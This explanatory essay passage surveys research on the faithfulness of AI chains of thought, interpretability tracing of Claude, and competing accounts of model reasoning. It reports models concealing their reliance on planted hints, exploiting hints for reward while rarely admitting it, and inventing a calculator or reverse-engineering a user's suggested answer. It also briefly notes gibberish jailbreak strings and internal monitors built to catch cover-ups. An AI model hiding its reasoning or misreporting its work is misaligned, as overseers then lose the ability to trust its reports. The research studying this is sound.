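If altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the step's score is ½ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks of earlier work. In one case, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

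A step with a low score may still be useful. A model stopped early may be unable to give the answer regardless of whether its last step was right, so that step can score low even if all the later steps would build on it. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, but the remaining half could contain later results and even the answer.

Retraining gave better evidence. The researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own chains with the low-scoring half removed. On new MATH problems, its average output then fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper gives the reduction as 66%, which is the share that remained.) The tokens it stopped writing were therefore unnecessary, at least on these problems.

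How much the written steps matter depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a step changed the answer for 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps on GSM8K. For Grok-4's reasoning mode, the figure was 15.7% on mathematics and 1.4% on judging the sentiment of short texts. This test can underestimate dependence when two steps contain the same information, but the low figure for sentiment is plausible because few people would need written steps to tell whether a film review is favourable. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) also found differences between tasks when it made models answer early. On MMLU, models could often give their final answer from the beginning of the chain, long before the text indicated what it would be. This happened much less on harder tasks.

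### One hint, from prompt to answer

Even written steps that affect the answer may leave out something else that affected it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with questions from MMLU and a graduate-level science test. The MMLU question about treating a lack of evidence as proof can illustrate the procedure.

The model first gets the question alone and correctly answers A, "appeal to ignorance". It then gets the same question with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor who is an expert in logic believes the answer is D, "burden of proof", and it answers D. The hint probably caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt is different.

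The model might acknowledge the hint in its chain of thought by writing that the professor is likely to know and that D seems plausible. Or it might write that people who rely on a lack of evidence are unfairly shifting the burden of proof, so the answer must be D. Someone reading the second explanation would see an ordinary mistake about logic and would not suspect that the hint had influenced the answer.

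Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One kind only rearranged the options and rarely had any effect. The other five added text, and the models switched to the hinted answer about a third of the time, in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. In a separate check, a program looked for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the chains that had none.

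| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the other method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
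| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The large disagreement about the professor shows that the results depend heavily on the definition, because a chain can mention the professor's opinion and then present a different argument as the reason for its answer. By Claude's judgement, the 12 models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. In some of the unacknowledged cases, the hint may not have caused the change, because a model that is about equally likely to choose either of two options can switch between them for unrelated reasons.

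Young's paper also summarises earlier work, including a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers, although the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic used the same six kinds of hint as Young and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for R1 is 74.8%. The gap may come from Young's more explicit hints, a looser standard or an updated version of the model, so no single percentage describes how faithful R1 is. Anthropic also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

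### Clues that take some working out

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is D" without writing anything, so it has little need to mention the hint in its steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on three small and medium-sized models, that steps can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a plainly stated answer without mentioning it but were more likely to write about a hint given as an equation.

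METR took this idea furthest, writing 131 clues of varying difficulty and pairing them with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue, a note in a log of software changes, gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

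METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for the model to use without written steps. Only three plausibly contained neither the model's working nor a mention of the clue. This standard is looser than Young's, because the model that claimed to have dreamt about multiplying 8 by 2 would pass. It suits someone who wants to find out what a model is doing and does not need the model to describe it honestly.

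METR also gave o3 the chains without the clues and had it judge whether the model had used one. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 3.8% of those in which it had not. It was almost as accurate when the clues were trivial. An unfaithful chain may still reveal that the model used a clue, for example by containing no argument that could lead to the answer.

These results have limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt that made models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models more willing to write about the clues. As models get better at answering without written steps, fewer clues require those steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores without steps are quoted above, came out after METR's test.

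### Models with hidden steps

Outsiders cannot repeat most of these experiments on the leading models of 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. The final answers are a poor substitute. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, and many of them may have kept their answers short for that reason.

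Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that failures in such models may not occur in the newest ones. Decorative steps also occur in a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. The theoretical limit on a single run also applies to hidden models if they are transformers with a fixed number of layers. Opus 4.5's rise from 45% to 90.6% shows that writing steps can greatly help a leading model, even when the public cannot read them.

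It is harder to tell whether the hidden steps reflect what produces the answers. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic and helped build Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably does not encourage faithful chains of thought.

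## What happens inside a model as it works out an answer

The steps a model writes down can be incomplete or misleading, so some researchers study the activity inside the network instead. They look for activity that represents an idea, such as Texas, and change it to see whether the answer changes. They have found intermediate steps that a model never wrote down, and a case in which a model added numbers one way but described a different method. So far, they have explained only a minority of the answers they have tried to trace.

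### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, responded to a range of short prompts. Models like this have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, simple units that process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons, called a replacement model in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so one that responds to passages about Texas is called a "Texas" feature.

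They then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the later ones. In simplified form,

influence = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection.

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4, and its connection to a feature that favours the word "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. Researchers map the computation by tracing these influences back from the answer and dropping the weak ones.

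The map describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. To test the map, the researchers suppress or add a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continued with "Austin". The map showed an intermediate step, evidence that Claude had not simply memorised a similar sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other states' capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

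This is much stronger evidence of an unwritten step than a correct answer to a two-fact question, like the one about Tesla and radon. The map also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a learned association as well. Looking up two facts in a row is not a search in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, because the number of steps does not depend on what the model finds.

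The features represented ideas more than particular words. Claude used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. A map of its internal computation showed two calculations running in parallel. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get an approximate sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

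Schools do not teach this method, but it works as long as the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. Claude also used the last-digit feature for other sums, such as when it predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

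However, Claude described its method incorrectly. When asked how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by developing whatever method worked in training. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so unlike a chain of thought, the explanation could not have helped produce the answer.

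### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that writes one token at a time could do.

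Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break. In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. After an opening line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This counts as planning because the last word affected the words before it. Training a model to predict the next token can therefore teach it to prepare for later ones. But the plan covered only one line, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the other poems, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the words Claude had planned.

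### An answer worked out backwards

Working towards a chosen ending can also produce a false justification. In one test, Claude was asked to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but it cannot calculate this cosine directly. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the map suggested that it was guessing. When the user wrote that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4.

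The map showed that Claude had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude wrote steps that led to those instead. A reader could easily miss the problem because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which is close to 0.8. In an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude actually found the root and kept to the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested.

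Working backwards can be a valid method. Gemini may have found the weight of the sugar loaf by dividing the total by the price, both of which the ledger recorded. Claude, however, had only an unsupported suggestion, and it presented a number derived from it as the result of a calculation. The Claude example is artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find, so it does not show that tracing can detect such cases in ordinary use.

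### What the maps leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. These show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compute in these ways, but not that it usually does. The method also uses the behaviour of the attention layers without explaining it. In the cosine problem, for instance, the map cannot explain why Claude used the suggested answer.

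The examples come from one small model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws similar maps for popular open models, and other methods have found internal structure in larger ones. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* (2026) describes a study of seven large models, including GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. The researchers supposed that a model stores each word together with its role in the sentence, and wrote a formula for this. They used the formula to edit a model's internal record of "The spy helped the clever poet", moving "clever" from the poet to the spy. The model then behaved as if it had read about a clever spy. Such edits worked about 90% of the time. This matters for reasoning because even a simple argument requires tracking which description applies to whom.

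Researchers may sometimes be able to study the original network directly, which would avoid the errors of a replacement model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the neurons themselves are mostly understandable. Each neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary checks, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but partly overstated. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have the harder task of explaining how the neurons produce an answer together.

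### Plans in a network trained on invented problems

An earlier study avoided some of these difficulties by controlling everything the networks learned. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, entirely on computer-generated word problems. A much simplified version might state that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, then ask for Y. The shortest solution is to calculate X and then Y, ignoring E.

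The test problems used none of the solution patterns from training, so the networks could not have memorised the solutions. They solved 99% of problems of familiar length and about 80% of the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training. The networks almost never calculated a quantity they did not need, so they must have identified the necessary ones without writing anything down.

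To find out when this happened, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small programs that detect facts in a network's activity. Before the network wrote its first step, the probes identified whether a quantity was necessary with 99.8% accuracy on problems requiring 15 operations and 94.7% on those requiring 23. They also identified which quantities depended on which, including quantities the solution did not use. The same probes did much worse on an untrained network, so the information came mainly from the network's training. This information concerned the structure of the problem, and the networks still calculated the values one by one in their written solutions.

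A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The networks' mistakes suggest that they did use it. When a network calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually classed that quantity as necessary, so the probe could predict some mistakes before the network wrote anything. A 16-layer network also solved longer problems than a 4-layer network twice its size, even though both wrote out their steps. The extra layers probably helped the network decide what to calculate first, which it did without writing anything down.

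These networks had never trained on anything else, so general-purpose models may not plan in the same way. But the results show that predicting text can teach a network to separate relevant quantities from irrelevant ones, which many models failed to do in the problem about small kiwis.

### Brain-like parts and useful parts

A part of a network can also look important without contributing much to the answer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 17 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". People had solved the same kinds of pattern, made of icons instead of words, while researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity at the front of their scalps.

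Each attention layer contains many heads, which gather information from different tokens. The researchers ranked the heads in several ways and removed them in order. The table shows the largest average loss of accuracy beyond the loss from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Heads removed first | Extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most effect on the correct answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
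| Those that best represented the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most similar to the brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Those that attended to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Those that attended to the odd symbol out | 0.3 points at most | – |

The top row is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen those heads for their effect on the answer. A head's similarity to the brain recordings was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer, with an average rank correlation of 0.017, which is a more informative result.

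The heads that attended to the odd symbol tended to focus where people looked, yet removing them reduced models' accuracy less than removing random heads did. Removing 800 of them lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. A head has to attend to something even when its output hardly matters, so a humanlike pattern of attention may be a by-product. The comparison with human gaze is also weakened because the odd symbol was the right answer in five of the eight patterns, and people may have looked at it for that reason.

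Removing 130 of the heads that attended to repeated symbols lowered the same model's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a program could still identify the pattern perfectly from the activity of later heads. A model can therefore contain the information it needs and still give a wrong answer, so probe results need support from interventions.

ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) presents the study as evidence that AI does not solve problems as people do. That goes too far, because the recordings may reflect looking and attention as well as reasoning, and nobody knows which part of the signal people's answers depended on. The study used only eight patterns and required immediate answers. Other heads may also have compensated for some of the ones the researchers removed.

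### From complete explanations to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team originally wanted to explain a network's mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

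Anthropic's team increasingly needs its methods to investigate misbehaviour by models, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. These monitors don't need a complete map of the network.

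## Competing explanations of how the models succeed

Nobody can yet trace how a leading model arrives at a long answer, so explanations of its success rest mostly on its behaviour. Few people now dispute the successes. Kambhampati, among the strongest critics of calling such models reasoners, replied "We are in wondrous times" when Quanta Magazine asked him about the unit distance proof. People disagree about what produced the proof and whether the same process will work on other problems.

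### Retrieval helped by mumbling

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning they assemble text that resembles the many worked solutions in their training data rather than look up a stored answer. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to the former. He compares the models' written steps to words people mumble to jog their memory, which can help whether or not they make sense.

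Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, express this idea as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone).

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time from the question alone and 70% of the time when certain text comes before its answer. Training only has to teach the model to write text with this effect. The text needn't mean anything to a reader, and strings of gibberish can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

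The networks that learned mazes from swapped records are the best evidence for this view. The same group also trained existing models on questions with correct answers but wrong steps, and these models did better than models trained on correct steps. In another test, the group gave a grid with no walls to a network trained on complicated mazes. A search algorithm would have solved it with very little work, but the network failed and often wrote steps until it ran out of space. The length of a chain of thought can therefore be a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

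Kambhampati and his colleagues also worry that a model's steps can mislead readers. People who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the steps or a summary of them. The researchers recommend checking the answer instead of judging it by the steps.

The hypothesis is weakest on tasks where each step depends on the previous result. When networks tracked a series of rotations, filler could not replace the written orientations, so in that task the text had to hold correct information. Kambhampati and colleagues can accept this, because they argue only that the steps need not have a meaning people can read. A harder problem is that "approximate retrieval" has no clear limit. If a model can retrieve and combine pieces into a proof that nobody has written before, it is unclear what reasoning would add.

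### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell's claim is narrower and easier to test. She told Quanta Magazine that training models to reason does improve their answers, but that the text they write may not reflect how they reached those answers, and much of it can be removed. She does not propose a single mechanism, but she is concerned that some correct answers come from shortcuts, which will fail when they give different results from the intended rule. Her main evidence is the unintended rules that models stated for coloured-grid puzzles.

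How much this matters depends on the use. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which works by statistical associations that nobody understands. Scientists can still use such a method if they can check its results.

In her group's later tests with the same kind of puzzle, however, most of the mistakes looked more like general unreliability than reliance on shortcuts.

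### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. For example, if a network learns to copy binary numbers from even ones only, none of its training examples end in 1. Given an odd number, it may write a 0 in the last place, a mistake that a person who understood copying would not make.

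In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus presents Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as a new case of the same weakness. He accepts that many people also fail with eight disks, but argues that people often fail because they have too little memory, which does not justify a computer's failure. He adds that people built computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably. In June 2025, he predicted that models would be great on familiar problems and "suspect" on anything else.

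This prediction is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what was in their training data. A critic can explain any success or failure by supposing that the data did or didn't include something similar. Experiments with controlled problems avoid this difficulty. Those with invented word problems and programming puzzles suggest that networks can solve longer problems than they were trained on and combine skills in new ways, but have more trouble when a problem requires a new method.

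Marcus proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with conventional software that follows explicit rules. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call such hybrids the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University study that tested models designed for robots on the Tower of Hanoi. A hybrid with a planning program succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best model without one. The hybrid also succeeded 78% of the time with four blocks, which it had not trained on, while the others always failed. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was specific to this task, so the study does not show that the approach works for general-purpose systems.

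He also argues that companies have quietly adopted the idea. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he dates this to late 2023, when they began surrounding their models with conventional code. The article cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop. But that share is weak evidence of where the ability comes from, since the surrounding software needs a lot of code to open files and manage permissions however capable the model is. Models tested with identical tools have differed greatly in how many tasks they complete.

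The unit distance proof is a harder case for Marcus because the model worked without Lean. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* but pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts had failed. When OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or it might depend on Lean and computer-generated training data, "with no generality whatsoever" outside fields where programs can check answers. METR's late-2026 tests of work that is hard to check automatically do not settle the question, since models still did worse than people on one task but had improved on another.

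### Reasoning as people do

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defends the simplest explanation, that the models succeed because they reason. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and that people don't use the proof assistant Lean when they reason. He attributes Apple's negative results to a quirk of older models and thinks studying what models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away.

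The unit distance proof is his best evidence. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport explains, in an email that Marcus quotes, that mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote the important parts as a shorter proof. Text that only helped the model recall what it had already learned would be unlikely to contain an argument that experts could extract. It is hard to see how the steps could have been meaningless, although the transcript does not prove that every step contributed.

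Bubeck predicted that old weaknesses would disappear. Newer models do better on several of the puzzles, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed almost every deep logic problem when it could not run code.

There is less evidence that the models reason in the same way as people. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician quoted by Newport, reviewed the model's full output and credited its success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical methods. Most people who worked on Erdős's conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it, while the model kept looking for a counterexample. Claude 3.5 Haiku also added two numbers by a method that schools don't teach. A model could therefore reason validly but differently from a person.

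### People match patterns too

Critics often say that models match patterns, while people understand how the world works. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people and models differ in this way. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove.

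People chose the intended answer 71% of the time and struggled with many of the same questions as the models. Changing a single noun could make a large difference. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people gave the intended answer, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so they weren't just guessing.

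Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for which parts of the models caused the resemblance. Some attention heads responded mainly to the relation in a question, such as "north of" or "south of", and others mainly to details that should not affect the answer, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Removing the heads sensitive to these details made Gemma-4-12B's answers much less like people's. Removing the heads sensitive to the relation had less effect than removing heads at random. They found the same pattern across 15 models and conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

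The evidence about people is indirect, since the researchers could intervene only in the models. Some people may also read the stew question differently, assuming that the story mentions the stove because Ali is about to heat the stew.

The best models' answers were less like people's because these models avoided many of the mistakes people made. DeepSeek-R1 chose the intended answer 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%. Shared pattern matching therefore explains the weaker models better than the best ones. But the study undermines the common argument that sensitivity to an irrelevant word proves a model cannot reason, because people are sensitive to such words too.

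### Models and students in a detective game

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared models with people on longer problems from a detective board game. Players read about a crime, visit locations to collect clues and answer questions. In a sample case, a dead man has foam around his mouth and a small puncture wound in his chest, and players find evidence that someone recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is too bitter to swallow without noticing, so the best explanation is that someone injected him with it.

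The researchers used 11 cases averaging 2,900 words. The publisher does not distribute these texts online, so the models had probably not seen them. Five computer science students and 22 models answered the questions after the introduction and again after every location. Each answer earned 0 to 3 points, and the overall score rewarded solving the case early as well as getting it right in the end.

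| Player | Overall score | Estimated human percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 15th |
| Average student | 1.43 | 50th |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.45 | 53rd |
| Best student | 1.80 | 88th |
| GPT-5 | 2.10 | 98th |
| o3-pro | 2.14 | 99th |

Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the bottom quarter of human performers to roughly the top 5%. About half of this improvement came gradually with new releases, and the rest with the change to reasoning models.

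The percentiles depend on a bell curve fitted to only five students' scores. Those scores had an average of 1.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.315, so GPT-5's score of 2.10 was 2.1 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to the 98th percentile. Because there were so few students and questions, Leelawat and Griffin are 95% confident only that GPT-5 was in the top 14%.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers. It agreed with human markers almost as often as they agreed with one another, but the researchers had written the sample answers used in this check, so it could not show whether GPT-4.1 favours answers by other OpenAI models.

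The order in which GPT-5 visited the locations resembled the students' orders about as much as those resembled one another, which fits Bubeck's view. Both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did worse relative to the students on longer cases, as Marcus and Kambhampati might expect. The cases were new, but detective stories are a very familiar genre, so the game cannot show whether a model was reasoning from the clues or had learned how such stories usually end.

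### Names that assume an answer

Some researchers would rather not call any of this reasoning until someone identifies a mechanism. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that assume a program does what its author hopes. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may start to believe that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince people that it performed some part of understanding. Mitchell pointed out this passage to the Quanta Magazine essayist, who applies it to terms such as "chain of thought" and "reasoning model".

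Researchers can already meet McDermott's standard in simple cases. If they had labelled Claude's "Texas" features G0034, replacing them with the California features would still have changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Nobody has done anything similar for a long proof. McDermott's warning applies to critics too, because "retrieval" and "pattern matching" are also names without a detailed mechanism.

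An older name, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, which was mainly about the costs and biases of large language models. They described a model as haphazardly stitching together sequences of words by their probability, without any reference to meaning. Models still choose each token by probability, but Claude chose some rhymes before writing the line and other models have written valid new proofs, which is strong evidence that the stitching is not haphazard. A correct proof cannot settle the philosophical question of whether a model means anything by its words.

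### Where the explanations differ

Kambhampati and Marcus both expect models to fail the Tower of Hanoi once the solution gets long enough, so testing models on the puzzle cannot show which explanation is right. Kambhampati also predicts that meaningless written steps can work as well as meaningful ones, whereas Marcus's argument does not depend on models writing steps.

Kambhampati and Bubeck both expect training to keep improving models in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. An experimenter could test their competing views by corrupting a leading model's steps partway through a proof. If the steps only help the model recall what it has learned, the rest of the proof might still be correct, but if the model is reasoning through them, the proof should usually fail. Outsiders cannot do this experiment while companies keep the steps hidden.

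The table shows what each explanation most naturally predicts, though the explanation's defenders have not made an explicit prediction for every case. A dash means the explanation implies nothing definite.

| Case | Kambhampati | Mitchell | Marcus | Bubeck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer puzzles without code | Failure beyond some length | – | Failure beyond some length | Success in new models | Newer models get further, but unevenly |
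| Rules stated with correct grids | – | Some unintended | – | Mostly intended | 19% to 27% unintended or wrong in 2025 models |
| Training on swapped steps | Little harm | Little harm | – | Harm | No harm in small networks |
| New proofs without a checker | Possible but unreliable | Possible, route unknown | Rare | Success | One famous success, failure rate unknown |
| Changing an irrelevant noun | Accuracy changes | Accuracy changes | Accuracy changes | Little change in new models | Large changes in people and many models, fewer mistakes by the best models |
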